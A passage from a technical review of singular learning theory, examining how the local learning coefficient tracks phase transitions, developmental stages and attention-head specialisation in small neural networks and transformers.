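The theory therefore predicted the direction of the switch correctly and its position almost correctly, but only with a term that the large-*n* argument treats as negligible. Without that term, the predicted position is about a quarter below even the lower end of the observed range. The paper's probability model halves the squared error, but the listed losses are not halved. Halving them would move the predicted switch to about 1,300, so the sampled result fits the losses as listed. The calculation also required the loss and λ of both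 polygons in advance, so it is not a label-free forecast.

### What gradient descent did

The researchers trained on 1,000 data points. They started 30 runs near a square, with a little noise, and another 400 from posterior samples drawn at *n* = 100. Training moved between plateaus whose losses matched the calculated critical points. Only about a quarter of the first 30 runs made any transition. The longest path began at a square with one of its four features switched off and led through a better square to the pentagon, then to the pentagon with a positive bias.

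The estimated LLC rose whenever the loss dropped from one plateau to the next, a pattern the paper calls "opposing staircases". The estimates for the most degenerate squares were negative, and so invalid, but still in the right order.

The same solutions appear in both kinds of learning, but the switches between them differ. At 1,000 data points, the free-energy formula gives odds of about 1,700 to 1 for the hexagon over the pentagon, yet no training run went from the pentagon to the hexagon. Chen and colleagues suggest that the two regions may be far apart or separated by a high barrier, or that the move may be improbable at each step. Some runs did give the pentagon a positive bias, although by the same formula the posterior would favour that change only above roughly 1,600 data points.

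The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis proposes a link between the two kinds of learning that is weaker than a step-by-step match. It holds that if training moves from one solution to another, the posterior switches between the same two solutions at some sample size *n*, which need not match the size of the training set. The hypothesis does not require the reverse, so the missing hexagon does not refute it.

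This makes the hypothesis fairly easy to satisfy. If we ignore the constants, a move that lowers the loss has a Bayesian antecedent exactly when it raises λ. All the observed moves appeared to raise λ, though for two moves between very degenerate squares, the constants left it uncertain whether an antecedent existed. A drop in loss with a clear drop in λ would count against the hypothesis. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) later derived predictions for reinforcement learning from the hypothesis.

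### Three meanings of "phase transition"

The term "phase transition" has three different meanings here. One is a Bayesian transition, a change in where the posterior concentrates as the amount of data grows. Nothing moves through parameter space, because each sample size has its own posterior. Changing the posterior's temperature while keeping the data fixed can also cause similar reorganisations, as Plummer (2026) found in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*.

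Chen and colleagues call a transition during training a dynamical transition. It happens within one run on a fixed dataset, when the parameters stay near one critical point for a while and then move near another.

An S-shaped loss curve shows only that the loss stayed nearly level, fell steeply and levelled off again. In a comment on the terminology, Murfet wrote that he knew of no agreed formal definition of the phase transitions that deep learning researchers see in such curves. The curve may reflect a training transition, but showing this requires evidence about the parameters. Researchers could check the arrows directly in the toy model, but they usually don't know the critical points of a large network.

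### Does a Bayesian theory apply to gradient descent?

A common objection to singular learning theory is that it describes Bayesian learning, whereas people train networks by gradient descent. Joar Skalse (2023) rejects this objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, arguing that gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling in practice. In the discussion below the post, Murfet said he probably considered the gap larger than Skalse did, and another commenter called the distinction much more important than many people realise. The missing hexagon is a small example that supports their view that the difference matters.

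Skalse's main objection was that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise to new data, because a low λ need not mean a simple function. He gave the example of an overparameterised 15-parameter polynomial model in which, he argued, the more complicated solution has the lower λ. Commenters disputed the example, but the lookup-table model of Lau and colleagues illustrates the same point.

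Murfet largely agreed. He thought that the theory came close to explaining how a model with too many parameters can generalise at all, but was far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. He saw its promise in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure, and Skalse agreed that it could help there. Murfet's concession matters more for using the LLC to predict how a network will behave on new inputs than for using it to detect structure.

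Skalse also objected that the main theorems concern the limit of infinite data. Murfet replied that whether the limit is useful at realistic sample sizes is an empirical question, and cited the toy model as an encouraging case. But *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that with finite data, the error may become very large as the number of parameters increases, and may even grow exponentially. The toy model has only 18 parameters, so its success provides little reassurance that the limit is useful for networks with billions.

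More recent work tries to derive the link between the two kinds of learning. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) models late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which the LLC affects how freely the parameters can move. Under its assumptions, gradient descent settles locally into a version of the Bayesian posterior with a different temperature, restricted by which regions training can reach. This could accommodate the missing hexagon. But the derivation assumes the LLC is roughly constant within the region, so it describes training between transitions better than the transitions themselves.

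*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies an idealised form of noisy gradient descent with a very small learning rate. Once the parameters reach zero loss, noise moves them to other zero-loss solutions. Larsson's results suggest that the parameters drift towards solutions with a lower λ, and that this drift grows without limit near those solutions.

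The loss *w*₁²*w*₂⁴ from the previous section illustrates this. Away from the crossing, λ is 1/2 on the axis *w*₁ = 0 and 1/4 on the axis *w*₂ = 0. Suppose the process starts on the axis *w*₁ = 0, where λ is higher. As it gets closer to the crossing, small sideways movements raise the loss less and less. This creates an average pull toward the crossing equal to 2 divided by the remaining distance. When the process reaches the crossing, it moves onto the other axis and stays there.

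Larsson has not proved that the full process converges to this limit, or shown how to join its behaviour on different sets of solutions into one path. The theory assumes noise that is equally strong in every direction, unlike the noise in ordinary stochastic gradient descent, and excludes networks with ReLU activations. It also describes movement at constant loss, where λ falls. In the polygon transitions, λ rises because the loss falls enough to compensate.

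### Grokking as a choice between basins

Grokking is closer to Larsson's case, because the network already fits its training examples when it begins to generalise. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) describes grokking as a move from a basin, or low-loss region, of solutions that memorise the examples to a basin of solutions that have learned the rule. Because the two basins have almost equal training losses, the *nL* terms nearly cancel, and with enough data the posterior favours the basin with the lower λ.

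Cullen and colleagues warn against treating sample size as a stand-in for training time, because the dataset stays the same throughout training. The posterior may assign more probability to the generalising basin from the start, but that does not explain the delay before gradient descent reaches it.

A two-layer network whose hidden units square their input was trained on addition modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately. The estimated LLC rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on unseen examples improved. The LLC estimates therefore revealed a change that training accuracy did not, even though they used only the training data.

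This result supports the LLC as a signal, but it does not show that the LLC is a better signal than curvature. An estimate of the Hessian's trace also peaked before the network generalised and followed the LLC closely until the end of the transition. After that, the trace rose while the LLC continued to fall.

The paper's formulas for λ do not establish the proposed order either, so the evidence for a move to lower λ comes from the measured curves. For 1,024 hidden units, the generic formula for the generalising solution gives a λ of about 81,000, while the upper bound for the memorising solution is about 27,000. These figures are not comparable because the memorising calculation holds the first layer fixed and counts only the output weights. A generalising solution that used fewer distinct hidden units would have a lower λ, but the estimated LLC of the trained networks kept growing with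 width.

### A sharp transition in copy heads

In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) apply Bayesian theory to a component closer to those of language models. They study a copy head, which does the job of the previous-token head in an induction circuit. Their network has one attention layer and must output the previous token at each position.

The researchers average over the network's weights to obtain a posterior over attention patterns. They then reduce the problem to a competition between two patterns, attending equally to every position and attending only to the previous token. With standard softmax attention, in which the attention weights at each position add up to 1, these patterns are separate minima of an effective free energy. At about 300 training sequences, the previous-token pattern becomes the better one and the predicted solution jumps to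 it, which physicists call a first-order transition. The number of sequences needed for this jump grows roughly as *L* log² *L* for sequences of length *L*.

Linear attention, which omits the softmax, behaves differently. The network first begins to attend equally to all positions, through a continuous transition, and then gradually shifts towards the previous token. The loss plateaus between these two changes, but its later decline involves no further phase transition, so a plateau followed by a fall is not enough to identify a phase transition.

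Networks trained with the Adam optimiser and samples drawn by SGLD both agreed closely with the theory. Training matched the posterior better here than in the polygon model, where gradient descent never found the hexagon. However, the reported results for linear attention include only the training runs that reached the best solution. All runs with softmax attention reached it.

The jump at 300 sequences is a Bayesian transition that occurs as the amount of data increases. Each point on the curve comes from a network trained on a different number of sequences, so the result does not show that a head forms suddenly during a single training run. The theory covers only one layer and an artificial copying task, and it assumes very wide networks and strong regularisation.

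Lavie and colleagues conclude that observable quantities show no sign of a first-order transition before it happens, whereas fluctuations grow before the continuous transition in linear attention. In the softmax theory, the copying solution already exists as a local minimum before it becomes the best one. But the behaviour of a network at the other minimum does not show that the copying solution exists, and the network's LLC, a purely local measure, would not show it either.

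## Stages in the training of two small transformers

Chen and colleagues could calculate the toy autoencoder's solutions in advance and then check which one the parameters were near. Nobody has a list of solutions for a transformer, so Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, split the training run wherever the estimate levelled off, and then looked for changes in the network that matched the splits. They call the period between two plateaus a developmental stage.

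One of the two transformers is a language model with about 3.4 million parameters. The other has 51,717 parameters and learns to do linear regression from examples in its input.

### Finding the plateaus

At each checkpoint of the language model, the researchers ran 20 SGLD chains of 200 steps. They used the same batches and random noise every time to reduce random differences between neighbouring estimates. They then fitted a smooth curve to the estimates with a Gaussian process, a statistical method for drawing curves through noisy points.

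Next, they computed the slope of this curve against the logarithm of the training step, because the LLC changes more slowly late in training. They placed a stage boundary wherever the slope was zero. The curve sometimes flattens between two rises without its slope reaching zero, so they also counted the flattest point between the rises as a boundary if its slope was below a set tolerance.

The boundaries therefore depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the use of *t* or log *t*, and the tolerance. Once the researchers have fixed these, the procedure needs no further judgement. A peak or trough of the smoothed curve counts as a boundary whether they use *t* or log *t*, because the slope against log *t* equals *t* times the slope against *t*, so both are zero at the same points. But the choice can affect whether a flattening counts. An LLC that rises by 0.001 per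 step has a slope against log *t* of 1 at step 1,000 and 17 at step 17,000.

The procedure gave five stages for each network. These are the eight in which other measurements found a significant change:

| Stage | Training steps | LLC | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | rises | The language model learns which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | rises | It uses position and learns common short sequences |
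| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | falls | Previous-token heads strengthen |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | rises | Induction heads form |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | rises | The regression model learns to predict zero |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | rises | It learns to use the examples in its input |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | falls | Many scaling weights shrink to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | falls | The shrinkage spreads to earlier layers |

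The boundaries at 6,500 and 40,000 steps are peaks of the LLC curve, and the one at 8,500 is a trough. At 900, 1,000 and 126,000 steps the curve only flattens, so those boundaries depend more on the settings.

The estimates were stable throughout training when localization was strong enough, even though most of these checkpoints are not minima. Chains started away from a minimum would be expected to move to lower loss and give meaningless estimates. Hoogland and colleagues speculate that the procedure may measure the LLC of some other function that has a critical point at the current parameters, but they leave this as an open problem.

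As with Pythia, the chains also reached points with much higher loss. The language model's estimates were on the order of 100, and the researchers set *nβ* to 21.7, so the average loss along a chain was about 4.6 higher than at the checkpoint. For comparison, guessing uniformly among the model's 5,000 tokens gives a loss of 8.5.

### The language model

The language model is an attention-only transformer with two layers of eight heads each. It trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, with no text repeated.

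A bigram is a pair of adjacent tokens. The bigram frequencies in the training data give the best possible prediction from the current token alone. The researchers measured how closely the model matched this strategy by computing the cross-entropy between these frequencies and the model's predictions. The cross-entropy reached its minimum near the first plateau, only 0.3 above the lowest possible value. So by the end of LM1 the model was predicting mainly from bigrams, for example completing "strugg" with "le".

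This plateau may stand out partly because of the tokenizer. The researchers had cut the vocabulary from about 50,000 tokens to 5,000 to keep the model small. They think the plateau might be less prominent with the full vocabulary, where each bigram is much rarer.

A model that only uses bigrams doesn't need information about a token's position in the text. To test when position began to matter, the researchers set the model's positional embedding, the learned vectors that encode each position, to zero. This made almost no difference to the loss until about step 900, after which the loss was higher without the embedding.

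During LM2 the model also learned common sequences of three and four tokens, such as "P/y/th/on", a word that the small vocabulary splits into four tokens. The researchers divided the average loss on the nth token of ordinary text by the loss on the last token of common n-token sequences. This ratio rose sharply, so the model was improving on these sequences specifically, not just using context better in general.

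The first trace of the induction circuit also appeared in LM2. A composition score uses the weights of two heads in different layers to measure how closely the directions the earlier head writes to match those the later head reads from. Near the start of LM2, these scores rose between the future induction heads and several first-layer heads. In later stages, the connection narrowed to the two heads that became previous-token heads. The circuit therefore began to form in the weights before any sign of it appeared in the model's predictions or attention patterns.

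To track the circuit's two halves, the researchers ran the model on thousands of random sequences. They measured how strongly each head attended to the preceding token, and this score rose through LM3 and LM4 for two first-layer heads. They also placed the same token twice in a sequence and measured how strongly each head attended from the second occurrence to the first. This score rose during LM4 for two second-layer heads. In-context learning, by Olsson and colleagues' measure, improved at the same time. For instance, the model became better at completing "D/urs/ley" once the name had appeared in the text.

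The induction circuit is the natural check for a signal of this kind, and the LLC stages match its formation, though not exactly. The induction heads appear in the stage that begins at 8,500 steps, and the LLC curve shows that boundary without using any head scores. But the previous-token heads keep strengthening across the boundary between LM3 and LM4, and the composition scores start to rise a whole stage earlier. The circuit therefore forms over up to a third of the training run, depending on which of these parts one counts, and the plateaus that divide this period do not each mark a single structure.

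LM5 runs from step 17,000 to the end of training. The researchers found no significant change in this stage. The smoothed curve suggests that it might contain further stages, but the researchers drew no conclusion because the estimates are so noisy late in training.

Olsson and colleagues had already found that transformers without attention layers learn bigrams, one-layer models learn somewhat richer patterns, and induction heads require two layers. The two-layer model passed through a similar progression within a single training run.

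### The regression transformer

In the second task, each sequence has its own hidden rule, a list of four numbers. Each input *x* is also four numbers. Its label *y* comes from multiplying each number by the matching number in the rule, adding the results, and then adding some noise. The transformer sees up to eight inputs in turn and has to work out the rule from earlier input-label pairs to predict each label. It has two layers with MLPs, and it trained for 500,000 steps.

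The rules average to zero, so zero is the best prediction that ignores the examples. The network learned this prediction before it learned to use the examples, much as the language model learned bigrams first. The network's mean squared prediction fell to about 0.1 just after the end of LR1, below the noise variance of 0.125.

In-context learning developed unevenly in LR2. At first the network improved on the early examples in a sequence while temporarily getting worse on the later ones. From about step 23,000 its use of the later examples stopped improving, but its predictions for the early ones continued to get better. The LLC has no plateau at this point. Performance on unusually large or small inputs also went through several phases within LR2, so the researchers suggested that the stage may contain substages.

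The LLC fell in LR3 and LR4. The network still improved slightly on typical sequences, but its in-context learning deteriorated on inputs drawn with more than three times the usual variance. The falling LLC indicated that the network was changing, but the researchers had to test it on unusual inputs to discover this loss of robustness.

The clearest internal change was in layer normalization, which brings a network's internal activity to a standard scale and then multiplies each of its dimensions (64 in this network) by a learned weight. In the final layer normalization, a large fraction of these weights went to zero during LR3 and LR4, so the network's prediction came to depend on only a handful of dimensions. In LR4, weights also went to zero in earlier layers, most of all in the layer normalization before the first attention block. The researchers had not used weight decay or dropout,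 two common ways of pushing networks towards simpler solutions, so the tendency towards simplicity must have come from the architecture and the training process.

Some attention heads also began to attend to fixed positions, such as the previous *x* or the previous *y*, regardless of what the input contained.

### Why the LLC can fall

A collapse like this can free other parameters. If a layer normalization weight and its bias are both zero, that dimension's output is always zero, so the next layer's weights for it can take any value. Each completely free parameter lowers λ by 1/2. If the next layer has 64 outputs, for instance, zeroing one dimension frees 64 weights and lowers λ by 32.

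Hoogland and colleagues offer this only as a conjecture about part of the decrease. The trained network's weights became small but did not always reach zero, and nobody knows how small they must be to count as zero. In the exact theory, a nearly free parameter still contributes its full 1/2, but its contribution to an SGLD estimate shrinks gradually as the curvature decreases. The measured decline may therefore reflect a network that is approaching a more degenerate solution but has not reached it.

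The fall during LM3 has no explanation. The researchers suggest that it may have to do with interaction between heads.

In LR3 and LR4 the loss and the LLC fell together, which is evidence against the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It is not decisive, because these checkpoints may not be near minima with well-defined coefficients. The toy autoencoder fitted a picture of learning as a series of steps towards lower loss and higher complexity, but that picture covers only part of what these transformers did. Hoogland and colleagues call a full account of these stages an open problem.

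### How well the stage division holds up

The stages recur when the initial random weights and the order of the training data change. In all five runs of the language model, the LLC curve had stages LM1 to LM4, and in three of them LM5 split further. All five runs of the regression model had the same five stages, with very little variation. This comparison of loss and LLC curves shows that the plateaus are reproducible, but it is weaker evidence that the same structures form between plateaus in every run. All runs of each model also used the same architecture and the same kind of data. The researchers call their results case studies and do not claim that other transformers develop in the same way.

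A signal that takes less compute than the LLC might have revealed the same boundaries. In the regression model, the loss curve clearly shows those at 1,000 and 40,000 steps, so the LLC adds the later two. In the language model, the boundaries are much harder to see in the loss.

The researchers also compared the LLC with the trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, but only for the regression model. They could see one of the four boundaries in these Hessian statistics. The statistics rose with the LLC early in LR2, then began to fall at about step 20,000 while the LLC was still rising. The LLC and the Hessian statistics both fell in the first part of LR3, until the Hessian statistics began to rise again at around step 120,000. The LLC and the Hessian statistics therefore aren't interchangeable here, although they moved together in Cullen and colleagues' grokking experiment until the network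 had generalised.

The Hessian's extra turning point may reflect a real change, since it comes shortly before step 23,000, when the network stopped getting better at using later examples. The LLC curve does not mark that change. Counting how many LLC boundaries the Hessian matches is a fair test only if those boundaries are the right ones. A fairer test would compare both measures with a list of changes that researchers had drawn up independently.

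The interpretation of the stages has the same problem, because the researchers started from the plateaus and looked for changes that coincided with them. So much changes during training that such a search will usually find something. The induction-head measurements are the best evidence, since Olsson and colleagues had already introduced them for another purpose. The scores for bigrams, position and common sequences are less independent. The case would be stronger with a count of how many changes fall near a plateau and how many do not.

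The method probably misses small changes. Hoogland and colleagues expect only "macroscopic" developments, such as the emergence of in-context learning, to affect the LLC of the whole network enough to produce separate plateaus. A flat or smoothly rising curve is therefore poor evidence that nothing of interest is forming. Measuring the LLC for single components or particular kinds of data might reveal more, and Hoogland and colleagues point to later work that does this.

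Estimating the LLC takes considerable compute for models this small. Training the language model took about 6 hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU, while estimating its LLC across all checkpoints took about 200. Each estimate used 4,000 sampling steps and the whole training run used 50,000 steps, so estimating the LLC at a dozen checkpoints takes about as much compute as training. For the additional runs, which used fewer chains, estimation took about 2 hours each on a TPU, Google's AI chip, compared with 1.5 hours for training. The regression model needed up to 72 hours on ordinary processors. The researchers expect the number of sampling steps per estimate not to grow with the size of the model. If so, estimation would take less compute relative to training for longer runs, provided that the checkpoints become sparser as training goes on.

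None of this shows that changes in degeneracy cause changes in structure, or the reverse. Hoogland and colleagues describe the evidence as suggestive and leave causation to future work. Testing for causation would require an intervention, such as altering training so that a structure does not form and then checking whether the LLC curve changes as expected.

### A solution that forms and then disappears

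The regression transformer lost robustness but kept its in-context learning to the end of training. With different training data, a network can learn a general method and later stop using it. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied this by fixing a set of *M* hidden rules in advance and giving each training sequence one of them. They trained 24 transformers of 2.65 million parameters, with *M* ranging from 1 to 32,768 and one network that received a new rule for every sequence. Each rule had eight numbers, and each sequence had up to 16 examples.

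A network can approach this task with ridge regression, which fits a rule to the examples by least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. This also works for rules that were not in training. The network can instead memorise the *M* training rules and average them, giving far more weight to those that fit the examples. Ideally, each rule's weight is proportional to exp(−4 × its total squared error), so a rule whose total is 1 higher than another's gets about 1/55 as much weight. This second method gives the lowest possible loss on the training distribution but does badly on new rules. As *M* grows, its predictions approach those of ridge regression, and its advantage on the training distribution shrinks.

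With up to 128 rules, the networks ended training close to the memorising method. With 362 or more, they ended close to ridge regression, and with 182 or 256 they ended in between. Networks trained on 16 to 128 rules first improved on new rules, as their predictions approached those of ridge regression, and then got worse as they specialised. They did best on new rules after about 2,600 steps with 16 rules and 14,700 steps with 128, out of 150,000. Panwar and colleagues had seen this pattern before, and Carroll and colleagues call it "transient ridge".

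The researchers also saw the detour in the networks' behaviour on a familiar rule. They recorded the predictions of every checkpoint of every network and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of data varies most. The second direction corresponded to the difference between ridge regression and memorising, although the analysis had no information about either method. The paths of the intermediate networks bent towards ridge regression before turning away. This bend could serve as another label-free signal, but random walks also produce such turns. The researchers trusted it only because the loss on new rules reversed at the same time.

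### Trading loss against complexity

If memorising gives a lower loss, why does the network come close to ridge regression at all? And if ridge regression comes first because it is simpler, why does the network leave it? Carroll and colleagues answer both questions with the free-energy formula, in which the weight of the loss relative to complexity grows with the number of data points *n*. Suppose memorising has the lower loss and ridge regression the lower LLC. If we ignore the smaller terms, the posterior favours ridge regression as long as

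log *n* / *n* > (difference in loss) / (difference in LLC)

and favours memorising after that. For example, if the losses differ by 0.01 and the LLCs by 10, the switch comes at about 9,100 data points. With more rules to memorise, the difference in loss should shrink and the difference in LLC should grow. Halving the first and doubling the second moves the switch to about 42,600.

When the number of rules, *M*, is small, memorising has both the lower loss and the lower LLC, so the network should go straight to it. When *M* is intermediate, the network should approach ridge regression first and then switch to memorising, with the switch coming later as *M* grows. When *M* is large, training should end before the switch happens. The observed paths followed this pattern.

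Each training batch contained new sequences, so the amount of data the network had seen grew during training, unlike in grokking experiments that reuse a small dataset. This makes the analogy between *n* and training time more natural, but Carroll and colleagues still use the formula only for qualitative predictions.

To check the explanation, they compared the losses and LLCs of the finished networks. As the explanation requires, the difference in loss between the two ideal methods shrank as *M* increased, and the LLC of the memorising networks rose, passing that of the ridge-like networks at about the point where transient behaviour began. But above 32 rules the LLC of the memorising networks stopped rising, which the theory did not predict. The researchers suspect that these networks had memorised the rules incompletely.

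The position of the crossing is also uncertain because it depends on the estimates for networks with few rules, and those were the networks whose SGLD chains had not fully levelled off. A standard convergence test gave poor values for most chains, but the researchers discounted this result because the remaining drift was small, at less than 2% for 22 of the 25 checkpoints examined. If the drift was upwards, the estimates for networks with few rules are too low, and the true crossing may lie at a smaller number of rules.

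Comparing finished networks also assumes that the ridge-like state in the middle of one run has about the same LLC as a network that stays with ridge regression to the end. The LLC curves during training only partly support this assumption. For some of the lower intermediate values of *M*, the LLC jumped around when the network began to abandon ridge regression, as expected for a move to a more complex solution. For higher values, the jump was weak or absent, even though the loss on new rules showed the same reversal. The LLC was falling in all the networks at about that time, perhaps because of a collapse of weights like the one in LR3 and LR4, and this could have hidden the jump. Someone with only the LLC curve would have missed some of the cases in which a network lost its general method.

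The networks with many rules present a problem similar to the missing hexagon in the toy autoencoder. For any finite *M*, the formula predicts that memorising will eventually replace ridge regression, but networks above the threshold showed no sign of this change. Carroll and colleagues consider several explanations. A network of this size may be unable to memorise so many rules accurately enough to benefit, and smaller architectures did have slightly lower thresholds. More training might help, but the network with 256 rules performed best on new rules at step 29,700, long before training ended, so lack of time alone does not seem to explain the threshold. The collapse of weights may make late changes harder, or gradient descent may not behave like the posterior. Their experiments do not decide between these explanations.

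## Attention heads told apart by their complexity curves

The LLC of a whole network doesn't show which part changed, and opposite changes in two parts can cancel out. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced refined LLCs, which measure degeneracy for one component, one kind of data, or both. They tested these on the same training run of a two-layer language model that Hoogland and colleagues had divided into stages LM1 to LM5.

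### One component, or one kind of data

The weight-refined LLC treats the loss as a function of one component's weights and holds all other weights at their current values. The volume law then applies in the space of that component's weights alone.

Holding the other weights fixed hides some degeneracy. The loss (*u* + *v*)² has λ = 1/2, because a change in *v* can undo a change in *u*. If we fix *v*, only one value of *u* minimises the loss, and λ for *u* alone is also 1/2. The same is true of *v*, so the two refined LLCs sum to 1, twice the λ of the full loss. A refined LLC therefore misses any degeneracy that requires two components to change together, and it can't be read as a component's share of the total.

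The data-refined LLC measures the loss on a different distribution, such as code instead of mixed text. Weights that only help to predict dates don't affect the loss on text without dates, so they add nothing to λ on that text. The definition requires that no nearby setting of the weights has a lower loss on the new data. Training on mixed text minimises the average loss over the mixture, so a nearby setting may well do better on code alone. The estimator still returns a number in that case, as it does for checkpoints that are not minima.

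To estimate both refinements at once, we split the parameters into the component's weights *v* and the rest, *u*, with current values *v*₀ and *u*₀. The localized posterior then covers only *v*, with a density proportional to

exp(−*nβL*′(*u*₀, *v*) − (*γ*/2)‖*v* − *v*₀‖²)

where *L*′ is the average loss on the chosen data. In practice, the SGLD chain updates only the component's weights and takes its batches from the chosen data. The rest of the calculation is the same, with *L*′ in place of *L*. Wang and colleagues used four chains of 200 steps, with *nβ* = 30 and *γ* = 200.

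### Sixteen heads in five groups

The model has eight attention heads in each layer, which gives 16 curves. They start out similar and diverge as training goes on.

To check whether the curves reflected what the heads do, the researchers classified the heads by other means. They used attention patterns to identify two previous-token heads and one current-token head in the first layer, and two induction heads in the second. A current-token head attends almost entirely to the token at its own position. They called the other 11 multigram heads, five in the first layer and six in the second. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, usually three or four, which may have gaps, as in "prevent ... from". Ablating these heads mostly harms the prediction of such sequences.

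They then grouped the curves with K-means, an algorithm that divides items into a chosen number of groups, keeping nearby items together. The algorithm did not use the head types. With three groups in the first layer and two in the second, the groups matched the types for all 16 heads.

The match is unlikely to be luck, since there are 168 ways to divide eight heads into groups of one, two and five, and 28 ways to pick out a pair. But the researchers chose the number of groups by eye, and the match depends partly on the algorithm. Of the four algorithms they tried, three isolated the induction heads in the second layer when set to two groups, and all four did so with three. In the first layer, only two reproduced the types with three groups. The other two put the current-token head with the previous-token heads and split the multigram heads instead. This other division does better on two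 of three standard scores for the quality of a grouping. The researchers distrust such scores when there are only eight curves, but without them the curves are not enough to determine how many types there are.

The groups came from the first run, so three more training runs provided a harder test. In the second layer, the grouping exactly matched the induction heads in every run, although two of these runs had only one induction head. In the first layer, three groups matched the head types in one run, but one head was in the wrong group in another, and the current-token head did not get its own group in the third. Some of the runs also lacked the fall in the whole network's LLC that defines LM3, although Hoogland and colleagues had found this fall in all five of their runs.

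### Stored information or importance

Wang and colleagues interpret the weight-refined LLC as the amount of information in a head. A head that has memorised many separate patterns should need more precise weights, and so more bits, than one that follows a simple rule. In the second layer, the heads with low values were those whose behaviour has a short description, such as "continue the repeated sequence" or "close the open bracket", while heads that had memorised many phrases had high values.

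The researchers ablated each head, collected the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most, and counted the distinct multigrams among them. Across the multigram heads, a linear fit on this count explained 78% of the variance in the final LLC in the first layer and 81% in the second. The fits used only five and six heads, respectively, and the count depends partly on a list of patterns that the researchers compiled by inspecting examples.

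The values may also reflect how much a head affects the loss. Wang and colleagues found that ranking the heads by final LLC gave nearly the same order as ranking them by resampling ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on a different text. Unlike the exact λ, the estimate depends on curvature. With these settings, a direction with a curvature well below 7 adds little to the estimate, so a head with little effect on the loss gets a low estimate however much it has stored.

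The disturbances are large enough to make this a serious concern. The final estimates were roughly between 20 and 50. With *nβ* = 30, this means the loss along the chains was on average about 0.7 to 1.7 higher than at the checkpoint. Setting a head's output to zero raised the loss by about 0.5 at most, so a typical disturbance in the chain raised the loss more than removing the head did. The estimates still sort the heads, but as with Pythia, the chains went far beyond the small tolerances that define λ.

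### Two induction heads that differ on code

Code repeats variable names and syntax, so Wang and colleagues expected the induction heads to have a higher LLC on code than on mixed text. They expected heads that store phrases rare in code to have a lower LLC on code, and both predictions were correct.

Measuring on code also separated the two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7 (layer:head, both counted from zero). Their LLCs on mixed text were nearly identical at the end of training, but 1:6 had a clearly higher LLC on code. Ablation supported the difference. The tokens whose predictions worsened most without 1:6 tended to involve punctuation and special characters, while those most affected by removing 1:7 looked more like ordinary prose.

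The heads also appeared to form at different times, since the code curve for 1:7 peaked several thousand steps before the one for 1:6. To check this, the researchers ablated one head at a time and tracked in-context learning through training. With either head ablated, the improvement in in-context learning coincided with the peak in the other head's curve. The refined LLC thus helped to date the formation of individual heads, which the plateaus in the whole network's LLC had not done.

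For the whole network, switching to children's stories, encyclopedia articles, scientific abstracts or other human languages mostly moved the LLC curve up or down without changing its shape. Switching to programming languages did change its shape, so someone who had not thought of code might have tried several datasets without separating the two heads.

The researchers repeated the code comparison on Pythia-70M, a larger model that also has MLPs. In one layer, the relative difference between the LLC on code and on mixed text separated the model's only previous-token head from the other heads. In the next layer, it divided the heads into two groups, and the group with the higher values on code consisted of the induction heads, with one exception.

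### A circuit for multigrams

In their most exploratory use of refined LLCs, Wang and colleagues asked what happens to simple multigrams as a two-layer transformer trains. A one-layer transformer can learn many of these patterns, but it cannot combine heads from different layers. They suspected that the two-layer model would first learn the patterns as a one-layer model does, then displace some of them as its layers began to work together.

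To test this, they trained a one-layer transformer and used its predictions as the targets for the two-layer model, so the loss became the average divergence between the two models' predictions. With this loss, the refined LLC of a head measures how precisely its weights must be set for the two-layer model to reproduce the one-layer model's predictions.

Early in training, these curves resembled the ones for ordinary text. Around LM3 they began to separate, falling for the multigram heads in the first layer and rising for those in the second. By the end of training, the values for the first-layer multigram heads had fallen as far, relative to their LLC on ordinary text, as the values for heads that had changed function entirely. This was unexpected because ablations had indicated that the first-layer multigram heads were still mainly involved in predicting multigrams. The researchers proposed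 that these heads had given up some simple patterns to pass information to the multigram heads in the second layer.

Ablations at two checkpoints supported the proposal. At step 8,500, replacing the output of first-layer head 0:7 with its average mainly made the model worse at completing words such as "transformation". At the end of training, the same ablation made it worse at predicting closing brackets and quotation marks, which second-layer head 1:5 also specializes in. Some patterns also moved between layers. Head 0:0 initially predicted "ago" in phrases such as "years ago", but by the end of training head 1:0 did so instead.

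A more specific test used path patching, which isolates the effect of some components on one other component. The researchers ablated the first-layer multigram heads, saved the output of head 1:5, and inserted it into a normal run. Any increase in the loss then had to come through 1:5. They used artificial sentences with either plain parentheses or a quotation nested inside parentheses. For the nested case, the loss began to rise around the time the first-layer heads were thought to have changed roles. For plain parentheses, the effect was small by the end of training, so 1:5 could close those without the first-layer multigram heads.

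The weights also support this conclusion. From LM4 on, composition scores rose between the multigram heads of the two layers and fell between the first-layer multigram heads and the induction heads. Wang and colleagues call the result the multigram circuit, and believe it is the first circuit for nested brackets found in a transformer trained on natural language. The causal evidence covers only one receiving head and one kind of pattern. For the other second-layer heads, the evidence consists of the composition scores and examples of patterns that moved.

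### Curvature and ablation on the same heads

Wang and colleagues also computed a simpler measure for each head, the trace of the Hessian, again with the other weights fixed. It only partly recovered the same groups. In the first layer, the current-token head stood out by the magnitude of its trace, and the previous-token heads had longer plateaus. In the second layer, 1:7 peaked later than the rest, but 1:6 could have been mistaken for a multigram head. The traces were unstable, which made it hard to tell a real peak from noise, and on code they were too noisy to interpret.

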